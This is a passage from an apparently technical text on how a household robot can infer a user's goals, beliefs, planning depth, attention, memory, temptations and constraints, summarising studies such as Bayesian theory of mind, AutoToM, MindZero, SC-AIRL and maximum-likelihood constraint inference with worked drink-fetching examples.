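Adding another possible goal also limits how confident the robot can become. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the user wants milk, which they know is in the refrigerator. After the user takes two steps towards the refrigerator, the robot is now only 82% confident that they believe the drink is there. Further steps can never raise this above 83%, because a user who wants milk walks the same way wherever they believe the drink is.

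### How people read one another's goals and beliefs

Much of the evidence for Bayesian inverse planning comes from psychology, where researchers proposed it as an account of how people understand each other. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) reports three experiments in which people watched animations of a figure moving through a simple maze. In the first, participants judged which of three marked goals the figure was heading for. In the second, they judged which goal it had at an earlier point on its path. In the third, they watched up to four complete trips and predicted the route from a new starting point. The table gives the correlation between people's average judgements and the predictions of four models, where 1 is a perfect match.

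| What the model assumes | Present goal (16 people) | Earlier goal (16 people) | New route (23 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| A goal that can change on the way | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| A final goal, perhaps with a stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| The goal is whatever the figure last moved towards | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The last model involves hardly any planning, yet in the first experiment it did almost as well as the best one. Most of the paths pointed clearly at one goal, so looking at the latest move was enough. The model failed mainly in mazes where the wall had a gap. When the figure walked around the wall instead of taking the gap, which was a shortcut to goal B, people took this as evidence against B and remembered it several steps later.

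In the first experiment, the model with one fixed goal matched people best with $\beta = 0.5$, because it could explain a detour only as noise. When the model allowed the goal to change, the best value was 2. A user who seems unreliable may therefore just have goals or beliefs that the robot's model doesn't include.

The figure in these mazes always knew the layout, so the 2009 experiments tested inferences about goals but not beliefs. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) also tested inferences about beliefs, using a story about food trucks. A hungry student leaves his office and sees a Korean truck parked nearby. He walks past it and around a building until he can see the only other parking spot, where there is a Lebanese truck. He then goes back to the Korean truck. Observers concluded that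 he wanted Mexican food most and had thought the Mexican truck was probably behind the building, although no Mexican truck appeared.

To reproduce this inference, a model has to keep track of what the student sees. The researchers call theirs a Bayesian theory of mind. For a single action $A$, it is

$$P(B, D, V, S \mid A) \propto P(A \mid B_1, D)\; P(B_1 \mid V, B_0)\; P(V \mid S)\; P(B_0, D, S).$$

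From right to left, the factors are the prior probability of an initial belief $B_0$, a set of desires $D$ and a situation $S$; the probability of a view $V$ from where the person stands; the updated belief $B_1$ that results from the view; and the probability of the action given that belief and those desires. On the left, $B$ stands for both $B_0$ and $B_1$. When the user in the kitchen opens the refrigerator and sees that it is empty, the robot has to update its user model at that moment. If the user then turns to the pantry, that is further evidence that they had expected to find a drink in the refrigerator.

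Sixteen participants rated the student's desires and initial beliefs in 73 such scenarios. The model's predictions correlated with their average ratings at 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. A version that assumed the student always knew where the trucks were did worse on desires (0.72) and failed to predict the belief ratings (−0.02).

The result for beliefs doesn't clearly favour the full model, though, because a rule that used only the direction of movement, with ten weights fitted to the ratings, predicted beliefs about as well (0.77). The rule's predictions fell into two clusters, whereas people's ratings were graded, and it did much worse on desires (0.62). In a second experiment, participants could not see where three food carts stood and had to infer their locations from the path of someone who could. The full model reached 0.91 and the movement rule 0.61. A robot that hasn't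 looked in the pantry today could use the same reasoning to learn about its contents from a user who heads straight for it.

These experiments test how people infer others' beliefs, so they don't show that the inferred beliefs are true. The student was a triangle on a screen, with no actual beliefs to compare the inferences with. If people share a mistaken idea of how others think, a model that matches their judgements will reproduce the mistake. The best value of $\beta$ in the food-truck study, 2.5, describes how reliable observers expect a walker to be, so a robot shouldn't use it as a measurement of its user. The researchers also left out five of their 78 scenarios because no rational agent would have behaved that way, although real users sometimes behave irrationally.

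### Wrong beliefs about what actions do

A user can know the present state of a kitchen, including where everything is, and still be wrong about its dynamics, meaning what an action will achieve. For example, someone who puts a warm can in the freezer five minutes before they want to drink it probably thinks freezers cool drinks faster than they do.

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, infer these beliefs by turning inverse reinforcement learning around. The usual method takes the dynamics as known and looks for the reward. Theirs takes the reward as known, on a set of training tasks, and looks for the dynamics the user seems to believe in. It assumes that the user chooses by the softmax rule, with values that satisfy

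$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim T}\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\right].$$

The value of an action is the reward the user expects from it, plus the discounted value $V$ of continuing from the state $s'$ they expect to reach. $T$ stands for the dynamics the user believes in. A program adjusts $T$ and the values together to make the observed actions as probable as possible, with a penalty for violating the equation. Suppose a user who wants a cold drink in five minutes puts a can in the freezer. This is a poor choice under the true dynamics but a good one if cans cool quickly, so the program infers a $T$ in which they do.

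Observing the user on one task is not enough to estimate $T$, because the program could explain any behaviour by assuming the user thinks every action leads straight to the goal. Reddy and colleagues therefore observe the user on several tasks with different goals and fit a single $T$ to all of them. They also try restricting $T$ to outcomes that some available action could really produce. This suits users who have mixed up the buttons on a machine, but not users who expect something impossible.

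*Where Do You Think You're Going?* tests its method on simulated users whose beliefs the researchers already know. In one test, the user steered an object as though inertia did not exist, and the method recovered exactly that belief. In another, users on a seven-by-seven grid were wrong about what each arrow key did. The method learned these beliefs much more easily when the confusion was the same everywhere than when it varied from square to square. Both tests used 1,000 demonstrations per task.

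Reddy and colleagues then asked 12 people to play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Each of the nine possible landing sites was a separate task, and each person played 45 rounds with help and 45 without. Using their method, the researchers inferred that people played as though the game ran more slowly than it did. To help, a program took the player's key press, predicted where the player expected the craft to go, and fired whichever thruster would actually bring it closest to that point.

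With help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less often (both differences were significant at $p < 0.0001$). They also made 84 actions per minute instead of 18. On a scale from 1 to 7, their agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25, and with "I intuitively understood the physics of the game" from 4.58 to 6.00.

These are large improvements, but they don't establish what the players believed. Nobody can observe a player's beliefs directly, so Reddy and colleagues take the success of the help as a sign that the inferred beliefs were accurate. The help also cut the craft's average speed by 30%, which might benefit a player who understood the physics perfectly but reacted too slowly. Reddy and colleagues point out that people may know the real dynamics but plan with a simpler version because the full one is too demanding. That would be a difference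 in the planning algorithm $A$, and telling such a user how fast the craft falls would not help.

The inferred model was also not very personal. To balance the order of the two conditions, the researchers helped each player with a model fitted to earlier participants' unassisted play, then checked that the player's own data led to the same model. The models of continuous tasks had at most seven adjustable numbers. The method also assumes that the user's beliefs stay the same throughout. Reddy and colleagues found that learning the dynamics without knowing the rewards was usually too difficult, which fits the ambiguity Armstrong and Mindermann described.

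### Using a language model to list the possibilities

All of these methods need somebody to write down the possible beliefs in advance. *Who Knows What* (2026) notes that Bayesian methods can weigh competing hypotheses only after someone has specified the variables, how they depend on each other and how to score the evidence. This is manageable for two parking spots but impractical for a whole household, where a user might think that the drinks are in the garage, that guests finished them or that the robot has already poured one.

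Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, hand this work to a language model and keep Bayes' rule for combining the results. Given a story and a question about someone's mind, their system proceeds as follows:

1. The language model extracts what happened, in order: states, actions and anything people said.
2. It proposes the smallest set of hidden variables that might answer the question, such as what the person saw and what they believe.
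3. For each hidden variable it suggests a few possible values, and the system discards the improbable ones.
4. The language model estimates each probability the calculation needs, such as how likely a person with a given belief and goal would be to act this way.
5. The system combines these numbers by Bayes' rule. If the answer is too uncertain, it adds another variable or an earlier moment and tries again.

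In one test story, a monkey damages a florist's roses while she isn't looking, and she starts arranging them for a customer. The system estimates whether she believes the roses are fresh. Its first attempt leaves out her actions and assigns each answer a probability of 50%. It then adds her action and her goal, which suggest that she believes the roses are fresh, because a florist who wants a beautiful bouquet would not use roses she knew were spoiled.

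AutoToM decides when to stop searching by scoring a set of variables with $U = -H - \alpha |M|$, where $H$ is the entropy of the answer (a measure of uncertainty), $|M|$ is the number of hidden variables and $\alpha$ is the penalty for each one. For the florist, two answers at 50% have an entropy of 0.693. Subtracting a total penalty of 0.04 gives a score of −0.733, just below the threshold of −0.693, so the system continues. The score doesn't measure whether the answer is right, so a confident mistake in the estimated probabilities would end the search early.

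On five sets of test questions, the first version of AutoToM answered 80.9% correctly. GPT-4o, the language model it used for its estimates, scored 63.4% when it answered directly. The gap was largest on questions about a person searching for an object at home, where AutoToM scored 75.5% and GPT-4o 44.0%, worse than guessing between the two options. Models specified by hand scored 82.7% overall, so choosing the variables automatically lowered accuracy only slightly. GPT-4o is now an old model, but the conference version of AutoToM also outperformed large reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

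Zhang, Jin and colleagues report that the language model sometimes generates irrelevant hypotheses, estimates probabilities poorly when several hypotheses are similar, or leaves out a variable that matters. The system also takes a lot of computation, since every question requires many calls to the language model. Without the step that discards improbable hypotheses early, it used 53% more text for about the same accuracy.

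A language model can also supply the alternatives that the person turned down. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (Chen, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two people sharing a burrito, which suggests that they are close unless the food truck had only one left. In the paper's system, one language-model component lists what the pair could have done instead, another rates each option for effort and social risk, and a Bayesian model draws the conclusion. The system captured people's judgements in six preregistered experiments with 1,554 participants, though here too it was tested against what observers think. Similarly, for the kitchen robot, a user's walk to the refrigerator is weak evidence of what the user believes if a ladder is blocking the pantry door.

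### Making the estimate fast enough to use

A robot that needs a minute to work out what the user believes will often be too late to say anything useful. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, left AutoToM out of their tests of live assistance for this reason. They train a small language model to write out several hypotheses with their probabilities in one pass. During training, the model earns the reward

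$$R = \sum_i q_i \log\left[P(a \mid m_i)\,P(m_i)\right] - \sum_i q_i \log q_i,$$

where $q_i$ is the probability it gives to hypothesis $m_i$, and $a$ is what the person did. Nobody has to label the training data with people's true thoughts.

The drink example shows why this works. After one step towards the refrigerator with $\beta = 1$, the reward is −0.82 for a model that assigns all its probability to the refrigerator belief and −1.13 for one that stays at 50%. The reward is highest, at −0.69, for the 88% and 12% given by Bayes' rule. The training therefore favours the correct degree of confidence if the estimates of $P(a \mid m_i)$ and $P(m_i)$ are sound. In the household tests, those estimates came from a larger language model, so the small one could inherit its errors about people.

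Zhang, Lu and colleagues measured how much faster a simulated person finished chores, such as setting a table, with a helper that guessed the person's goal. A model with 4 billion parameters gave a speedup of 2.3% before this training and 19.1% after. Google's Gemini 3 Flash gave 17.7%. Qwen3-235B, a much larger open model, gave 12.3% and needed more than five times as much computation. In a simpler grid world, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 gave no speedup because their guesses kept changing and the helper kept turning around.

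Keeping several hypotheses was important. When the trained model could give only its best guess, the household speedup fell to 10.3%, and without the second term of the reward, which discourages premature certainty, it fell to 5.2%. Removing the prior reduced the speedup less, to 17.0%, but the model could then increase its reward by including every object in the home in the goal, which makes almost any action look probable.

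Twelve people then took the simulated person's place. The trained model sped them up by 19.7% and Gemini 3 Flash by 23.4%, each with a standard error above six percentage points. The difference between the models was not statistically significant, but a study this small could easily miss a real difference.

The helper in these tests had to guess what people wanted but didn't have to identify their false beliefs. A robot that has to explain itself needs a separate estimate of those beliefs, because an explanation like "your brother drank it" corrects a false belief. Neural networks trained on behaviour often mix beliefs and desires in their internal representations. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) addresses this with a network that takes a person's movements and returns separate probabilities for beliefs and desires. The researchers test this separation by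 changing one and leaving the other alone.

To estimate the expected policy, the robot also has to consider what the user thinks the robot believes. MindZero does not model beliefs about beliefs, but AutoToM does. On a set of questions about them, AutoToM scored 72.5%, compared with 50.0% for GPT-4o.

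## Estimating how far and how well the user plans

So far the robot has assumed how the user plans and treated any departure from the best action as random error, but some departures are too regular to be random. Suppose again that the refrigerator is faulty and the can inside is lukewarm. Allowing for effort, the can is worth 2 to the user and is one step away. An iced drink from the pantry is worth 6 but takes four steps: walking there, opening a bottle, pouring and adding ice. The user takes the can every time. Then somebody starts leaving a poured drink in the pantry, so the iced drink is only two steps away. From then on, the user goes to the pantry.

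A user who looks two steps ahead would do this. At first, two steps along the pantry route lead only to an open bottle of warm drink, which looks worthless. After pouring the drink, the user is two steps from the ice.

The softmax rule cannot produce this pattern. It gives the can a probability of

$$\frac{e^{2\beta}}{e^{2\beta}+e^{6\beta}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{4\beta}},$$

which is never more than 0.5. It reaches 0.5 only when $\beta = 0$, and then the rule predicts a coin toss after the change as well. With $\beta = 1$, the user's first choice has a probability of 2%. The rule depends on what each option is worth, but not on how hard it is to work that out.

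Impatience is a more serious alternative explanation. With a discount factor of 0.5 per step, the can is worth $0.5 \times 2 = 1$, while the iced drink is worth about 0.4 at four steps and 1.5 at two. An impatient user would therefore switch too. To tell the two apart, the robot would have to observe the user's choice with a larger reward at the same distance. If the iced drink were worth 20, the impatient user would value it at 1.25 and walk to the pantry, while a user who looks two steps ahead would still not see it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) proves that no discount factor can reproduce a cutoff, because discounting always leaves distant rewards some weight. The difference matters for explanation because "I'm going to add ice" gives new information to the user who stopped looking too soon,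 but the impatient user already knows it.

### Treating depth as a hidden budget

Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, assume that a person runs a sensible search for the best action but stops it early. The length of the search is the person's budget $b$. Nobody can observe the budget, so the model averages over the possible values:

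$$P(a \mid s) = \sum_b p(b \mid \eta_i)\,\pi(a \mid s; R_\theta, b)$$

Here $\eta_i$ describes how often person $i$ uses each budget, $R_\theta$ is the estimated reward function, and $\pi(a \mid s; R_\theta, b)$ is the probability of action $a$ after a search of length $b$. A program adjusts $\theta$ and $\eta$ together to make the observed actions as probable as possible. For example, a user might look two steps ahead 70% of the time and four steps otherwise, and always take the best option in view. This user will take the lukewarm can on 70% of trips, but will never take it once the iced drink is two steps away.

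One trip can reveal a lot about planning depth if the robot already knows what the user wants. Suppose the robot considers depths of two and four equally likely and assumes softmax choice with $\beta = 1$. A user who looks four steps ahead takes the can 2% of the time, while one who looks two steps ahead compares 2 with 0 and takes it 88% of the time. If the user takes the can once, the robot assigns 98% probability to a depth of two. If the robot didn't know how much the user liked ice, the trip could equally mean that they didn't care for it.

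Running a separate search for every possible budget would be slow. Jacob and colleagues avoid this by using "anytime" algorithms, which can stop at any moment and return their best answer. A search that looks 20 steps ahead has already looked 1, 2 and 3 steps ahead, so one run with the largest budget provides every term in the sum.

They first tested the method on five simulated agents in mazes with five exits, each with its own reward. The agents looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead and used a rough formula, based on the distance and value of the exits, to judge the positions they reached. The program had to infer both the rewards and the depths from the agents' routes. It then predicted 44% of their moves in new positions, compared with 20% for a softmax model and 16% for a model with a fixed depth of 20. It also recovered the depths almost perfectly, whereas the softmax model gave all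 five agents much the same $\beta$. This was a very favourable test, since the agents planned in exactly the way the method assumes.

With real people, the method predicted behaviour with little or no advantage over the alternatives. Jacob and colleagues used records of 46,994 rounds of a game in which a speaker describes one of three colours for a listener to pick out. A speaker might call a purplish patch "blue" if one of the others is more obviously purple. The budget here is the number of times the players reason about how the other will use or understand a word. With players grouped by skill, the model identified the right colour 84.0% of the time and a softmax version 83.9%. With rounds grouped by difficulty, the model did slightly worse than softmax (82.7% against 83.5%).

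In chess, the budget model predicted 44.17% of players' moves. A strong earlier method, which adjusts how far a player's first instincts guide the search, predicted 43.77%, and a model without any search predicted 42.06%.

The inferred budgets were more informative than these scores suggest. In the colour game, the weakest pairs of players took words literally, while stronger pairs sometimes reasoned about each other. In chess, budgets rose with the player's strength, the opponent's strength and the time allowed per move. The time result is the best evidence that the budget measures something real, because the rules set the time limit and players with less time can't search as long. But these estimates describe groups of players, and a robot needs an estimate for one person.

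For a user model, the main advantage of a budget over $\beta$ is therefore that it specifies what kind of limit the user has. If a robot estimates that its user looks two steps ahead, it can use that to choose which steps of its own plan to mention. Assuming a budget can also save computation. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) caps the search at each moment, so a program that infers someone's goal doesn't need a complete plan for every goal it considers.

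### Letting depth depend on the situation

How far ahead people plan varies with the situation. Kim and colleagues cite evidence that time pressure can make planning shallower, and that people can stop thinking further along a path when they foresee a large loss on it. Their method, SC-AIRL (state-conditional adversarial inverse reinforcement learning), estimates a planning depth for each state in two stages.

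In the first stage, a program learns one reward function and several policies that share it. Each policy adds up rewards over a fixed number of steps $h$ and relies on a learned estimate for everything later. "Adversarial" describes the training, in which one network learns a reward that separates the person's actions from those of the policies, while the policies learn to earn that reward. This pushes the policies towards the person's behaviour. In the second stage, the program freezes the policies and fits a "router", a small network that takes the state as input and returns a probability for each depth:

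$$\pi(a \mid s) = \sum_h p(h \mid s)\,\pi^h(a \mid s)$$

This is the same sum over budgets, except that the probabilities now depend on the state. Because the policies share one reward, the program can't attribute a hesitation near a car to a brief change in what the person wanted. Kim and colleagues also had to keep potentials out of the reward, because over $h$ steps a potential adds $\gamma^h\Phi(s_{t+h}) - \Phi(s_t)$. This would put a value on what lies beyond the horizon and so give a policy foresight it shouldn't have.

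Kim and colleagues applied the method to two simulated road tasks. In one, 52 people had 30 seconds to cross a series of roads, and the possible planning depths were 2, 3, 5 and 10 steps. In the other, 47 people overtook cars on a three-lane highway, with possible depths from 12 to 24 steps, or 2.4 to 4.8 seconds. The researchers fitted a separate model to each person and tested it on road layouts or traffic scenarios kept out of training. The table gives the share of actions each model predicted correctly.

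| Model | Pedestrian crossing | Highway overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial method, unlimited depth | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One fixed depth | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Mixture of depths, fixed within each episode | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| SC-AIRL, depth varies with the state | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Plain imitation, no reward function | 68.9% | 79.4% |

For pedestrians, most of the improvement over the standard method came from simply limiting planning depth. On the highway, letting the depth vary within an episode contributed more. SC-AIRL also made simulated behaviour more realistic. Pedestrians simulated with the standard method stood still less often than real ones, by 15.5 percentage points, and SC-AIRL reduced this gap to 4.9 points.

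Plain imitation still predicted best in both tasks. In the highway task, participants took no action in 79.4% of the test steps, so a model that always predicted "no action" would have matched plain imitation and beaten SC-AIRL.

The case for SC-AIRL has to rest on its ability to separate what people want from what they do. In the pedestrian task, the inferred reward favoured stepping forward over waiting in all ten types of situation that Kim and colleagues compared, although participants waited more often in six of them. Someone waiting at the kerb still wants to cross, but plain imitation would capture only the waiting.

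The inferred depth may not measure foresight. Kim and colleagues show that if each policy's estimate of later rewards were exact, the number of steps over which it added up rewards would make no difference on average. The depths differ in practice because those estimates are imperfect, so "depth" partly measures how much a policy relies on a learned estimate. The two tasks also gave opposite patterns near other vehicles, where shallow policies became more important for pedestrians and deeper ones for drivers.

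Kim and colleagues compared their estimates with personality questionnaires. Participants with higher anxiety scores varied their planning depth less (correlation −0.30, $p = 0.033$), but the relation was no longer significant after adjusting for task performance. On the highway, more impulsive drivers changed their depth more when a car was close (correlation 0.42 after the same adjustment, $p = 0.003$). However, estimates of how much each driver's depth changed were only weakly consistent across repeated training runs on the same data (reliability 0.17 to 0.28). The correlation with impulsivity therefore comes from averaging runs that gave largely different estimates for the same driver, and a robot should not rely on such a measure for an individual user.

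Training took 4.0 to 4.4 times as much processor time as the standard method, and up to 75 hours for one pedestrian. A household robot could run this training overnight or over a weekend for a regular user, but it could not learn a visitor's planning depth this way.

### Planning with part of the scene

A user can look far enough ahead and still leave something out. They may know that there are drinks in the pantry, and would say so if asked, but plan the trip without considering the pantry. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) infers such omissions from behaviour, building on a theory of how people simplify a scene before they plan in it. For example, a driver who wants to overtake needs to think about the car in front and the one in the passing lane, but can ignore a car parked at the roadside.

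The theory calls this simplified picture a construal, written $C$, and treats it as a set of objects. The driver finds the best policy for the simplified scene and then follows it in the real one. The value of a construal is how well this turns out, minus 1 for every object the driver has to keep in mind:

$$\mathrm{VOR}(s,C) = V(s,\pi_C) - |C|$$

Banerjee and colleagues add habits of attention, so that the probability of choosing construal $C$ is proportional to $e^{\mathrm{VOR}(s,C) + H_\lambda(s,C)}$. The bias $H_\lambda$ might be a weight $\lambda_{\text{ice}}$ times the number of ice patches in $C$. In their example, a driver from southern California may have learned to pay less attention to ice than one from North Dakota.

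Suppose that a driver would lose 5 points on average by overlooking an ice patch. Including the patch adds $5 - 1 = 4$ to the value of the construal, so the driver includes it 98% of the time. A weight of −10 lowers the total to −6, and the driver includes the patch only about 0.2% of the time. If the ice is beside parked cars and the driver would lose 40 points by overlooking it, the total is 29, and the driver includes it despite the bias. In one of the researchers' simulations, a driver with a weight of −10 likewise crossed one ice patch and avoided another, while a driver with a weight of −100 crossed both.

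To infer the weights, a program considers every construal the driver might have had and works out how probable each one makes the observed trip:

$$P(\text{trip} \mid \lambda) = \sum_C P(C \mid s_1, \lambda) \prod_t \pi_C(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The program then looks for the weights that make the trips most probable. Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers making 125 trips each in a small grid world. They recovered the weights for ice and traffic cones well, but not those for parked cars. A driver who hits a parked car loses 100 points and the trip ends, so a driver at risk of hitting one will nearly always notice it, whether the weight is −50 or +50.

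They also tested whether ordinary inverse reinforcement learning could explain a driver who tends to ignore ice. They gave it the true rewards and let it add a bonus for driving on ice between cones and adjust the discount factor and the amount of random error. The simulated driver had crossed two ice patches about equally often, but the fitted model mostly crossed only one, behaved more erratically and sometimes missed the goal. A more flexible reward function might have fitted better, but only by representing the driver as enjoying particular patches of ice.

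Banerjee and colleagues then tested the method on ten traffic scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of recorded driving. The other vehicles followed their recorded paths, while a trained program drove the car whose attention the researchers wanted to infer. The program could see only one other vehicle on each trip, and three weights determined which one, based on how the vehicles were moving relative to the program's car. The researchers reliably recovered the weights of 215 simulated drivers, each from 80 trips, or about 12 minutes of driving. Because the drivers were simulated, the test shows that the calculation works in a complex scene but leaves open whether it describes human drivers. The method also assumes that the goal is known and that a driver's construal stays the same throughout a trip, whereas people often notice things on the way.

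*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes an approach from economics to limited attention, which assumes that getting information takes effort. The approach tests whether a person's choices fit any combination of rewards and required effort, and estimates both together.

Forgetting produces similar behaviour, but over a longer time. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) models a user who acts sensibly on a faulty memory, such as someone who looks for a phone in several unlikely places. When a memory changes, the model recalculates everything the user would conclude from it, including beliefs about earlier events. The program keeps a list of possible memory strengths and, for each one, a set of things the user might currently remember. After every action, it gives more weight to the combinations that made that action likely.

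In simulations of a T-shaped maze, where the user must remember an object seen at the start to know which way to turn, the program identified the user's memory strength in fewer than 100 steps. An assistant could use the estimate to choose between a small reminder and direct advice. Zhu and colleagues have not tested this on people, and they assume the assistant knows both the environment and the general way memory fails.

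### Temptation and changes of plan

Some users make a plan knowing all the facts, then abandon it. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, explain this by hyperbolic discounting, in which a delay of $d$ divides the value of an outcome by $1 + kd$. With $k = 1$ per day, \$100 today is worth 100 and \$110 tomorrow only 55. Thirty days earlier, the same two payments are worth about 3.2 and 3.4, so the person prefers to wait for the larger one, but changes their mind when the day comes. A constant discount factor never produces this reversal, because each extra day of delay reduces value by the same proportion.

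How such a person plans depends on whether they foresee the change. In one of the paper's examples, someone wants to eat at a vegetarian café, and the shortest route passes a doughnut shop. A "naive" planner takes that route, expecting to walk past, and ends up in the shop. A "sophisticated" planner foresees the temptation and takes a longer way round. Both value an action as

$$EU_d(s,a) = \frac{U(s,a)}{1+kd} + \mathbb{E}\left[EU_{d+1}(s',a')\right],$$

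where $U$ is the immediate benefit. They differ only in how they predict their next action $a'$. The naive planner assumes they will still weigh things as they do now, with a delay of $d+1$, while the sophisticated one resets the delay to zero, because that is how the choice will feel at the time.

Evans and colleagues use Bayes' rule to infer a person's preferences, beliefs, strength of discounting, random error and type of planner all at once. In their model, someone who walks towards the café but turns into the doughnut shop is either very erratic or naive. If naive, they must prefer the café, but not by enough to resist the doughnuts. In another case, a person makes three trips, two to a doughnut shop and one to the café by the long route. The program gives a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the café, whereas a model without changing preferences implies that they prefer doughnuts.

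That figure is only slightly better than even, and the human evidence for it is weak. Of 50 people who saw the same trips, 54% thought the walker preferred the café, with a margin of error of 7 points, so opinion may have been evenly divided. The other experiments are more useful. A group of 120 people who knew that the walker had accurate information and had chosen the café before rated temptation as the best explanation of the detours. A different group of 71, who knew neither fact, more often suggested that the walker had a false belief, such as thinking that a closed noodle shop was open, or simply preferred one shop to another. A robot should therefore work out what the user knows before it attributes a detour to weak will. Like the food-truck study, these experiments compare a program only with human observers.

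Peysakhovich (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, a paper for the 2019 AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society, explains the same kind of reversal by a conflict between two systems. System 1 is fast and automatic, and system 2 is slow and deliberate. The person chooses the action with the highest value of

$$r_2(a) - \psi\,[\,r_1(a^*) - r_1(a)\,],$$

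where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the rewards of the two systems, $a^*$ is what system 1 would choose, and $\psi$ is how much effort it takes to overrule system 1.

Suppose a doughnut is worth 1 to system 1 and −1 to system 2, while a kale smoothie is worth 0 to system 1 and 1 to system 2. The doughnut scores −1 and the smoothie scores $1 - \psi$, so the person eats the doughnut today if $\psi$ is above 2. If they are ordering for tomorrow, and the discount factor is 0.6 for system 1 and 0.99 for system 2, the threshold rises to $2 \times 0.99/0.6 = 3.3$. A person with $\psi = 3$ will therefore eat a doughnut today but order a smoothie for tomorrow.

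Peysakhovich simulated such people on a grid with a doughnut and a smoothie, setting $\psi$ to 5. They often walked around the doughnut to reach the smoothie, but ate the doughnut if they started close to it. A standard method that assumed rational planning inferred that they wanted doughnuts, even with plenty of data and the correct discount factors. An assistant that acted on this might offer a doughnut to somebody on a diet. Fitting the correct two-system model showed that only system 1 liked doughnuts.

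The choice of two-system model also mattered. In one version, system 1 foresees that system 2 will overrule it later, and in the other it doesn't. When Peysakhovich fitted the version without foresight to people who had it, the conclusion was as wrong as the rational model's. Fitting the version with foresight to people who lacked it still gave the right order of preferences. A robot that includes a bias in its user model can therefore still be badly wrong if it uses the wrong form of that bias. Treating system 2's reward as the person's real preference is also a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann described.

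### Choosing a planner for the available data

The best planner to assume depends on what the robot has been able to observe and what it needs to explain.

| What the robot has observed | Planner to try | What to say if it fits |
|---|---|---|
| A few trips with a known goal | softmax rule, with two or three depths as separate hypotheses | the fact or later step that the user probably lacks |
| Choices where the same outcome is sometimes near and sometimes far | hidden budget | the steps beyond the user's depth |
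| Hours of one person's behaviour in changing conditions | depth that varies with the situation | the later steps, in situations where the user looks less far |
| Many trips past the same kinds of objects, with a known goal | simplified picture of the scene | the object that the user leaves out |
| Long gaps between seeing something and acting on it | fading memory | a reminder |
| Plans that the user makes in advance and then abandons | hyperbolic discounting or two systems | usually nothing, because the user knows the facts |

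If the robot only has to predict familiar behaviour and has plenty of data, plain imitation is simpler and probably more accurate than any of these methods. A flexible network that learns the planner without assuming the planner's form needs far more examples than one household will provide.

For most household robots, the first row is the realistic starting point. Once the robot has estimated $\beta$, it can look for repeated mistakes. Random errors should be scattered, so if a user always overlooks the same option or always stops at the same distance, the robot should model them with a different planner. It should then check that the new planner also predicts trips that were not used to fit it. Each kind of limit added to the model makes past behaviour easier to fit, and the small gains in chess and the colour game suggest that a better fit may be hard to detect.

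Estimating memory and attention in real users will probably take more data than these studies suggest. Fewer than 100 steps were enough to estimate memory, and 12 minutes of driving were enough to estimate attention, but the users were simulated and planned exactly as the model assumed. Kim and colleagues had two 20-minute sessions of data from each real pedestrian, and some of their results still varied from one training run to the next.

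A robot can often explain its plan without choosing between these planners. If the user expects it to go to the refrigerator, they may have stopped planning too soon, not considered the pantry or forgotten what is in it. The robot can address all three possibilities by saying, "There are drinks in the pantry, and I'll add ice."

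## Estimating the constraints the user plans under

That explanation would not satisfy a user who thinks the pantry is off limits, because the plan breaks one of their constraints ($\tau$).

Constraints are worth modelling separately from rewards and penalties, partly because they carry over to new goals. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) gives the example of a car that has to avoid the scene of an accident wherever it is going. The robot could instead model the pantry as a place with a large penalty for entering, but a penalty carries over less reliably because a large enough reward outweighs it. If the robot assumes a penalty of 5 units, it will expect the user to enter the pantry for anything worth more than that.

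Constraints also need a different kind of explanation. A user with a bad knee who sees the robot heading for the top shelf may need to be told "I can go up there, even though you can't", but doesn't need to be told what is on the shelf. The robot therefore has to estimate what stops the user and whether the user thinks the same thing would stop the robot.

### Finding the constraint that best explains the detours

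Suppose there are four equally good routes from the living room to the garden, and two of them go through the kitchen. The robot watches the user make ten trips, none of them through the kitchen. If the user has no constraint, each route has probability 1/4, and the ten trips have probability $(1/4)^{10}$, about one in a million. If the kitchen is off limits, only two routes remain, and the probability is $(1/2)^{10}$, about one in a thousand. The trips are therefore $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ times as likely if the kitchen is off limits as they are if the user has no constraint.

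Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this reasoning into a general method. They assume that the robot knows the user's reward function, and they apply the softmax rule to whole trips instead of single steps:

$$P(\text{trip} \mid \tau) = \frac{e^{\beta R(\text{trip})}}{Z(\tau)} \text{ if the trip satisfies } \tau, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

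Here $R(\text{trip})$ is the total reward of the trip, and $Z(\tau)$ is the sum of $e^{\beta R}$ over every trip that the constraints allow. A new constraint spreads the probability over fewer trips, so each remaining trip becomes more likely. If the trips it rules out had a total probability of $m$, the likelihood of $N$ observed trips rises by a factor of $1/(1-m)^N$, provided none of the observed trips breaks the constraint. In the example, $m$ is 0.5 and $N$ is 10.

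The method then builds up a set of constraints one at a time:

1. Start with a model of the house that has no constraints, and a reward such as minus the walking time.
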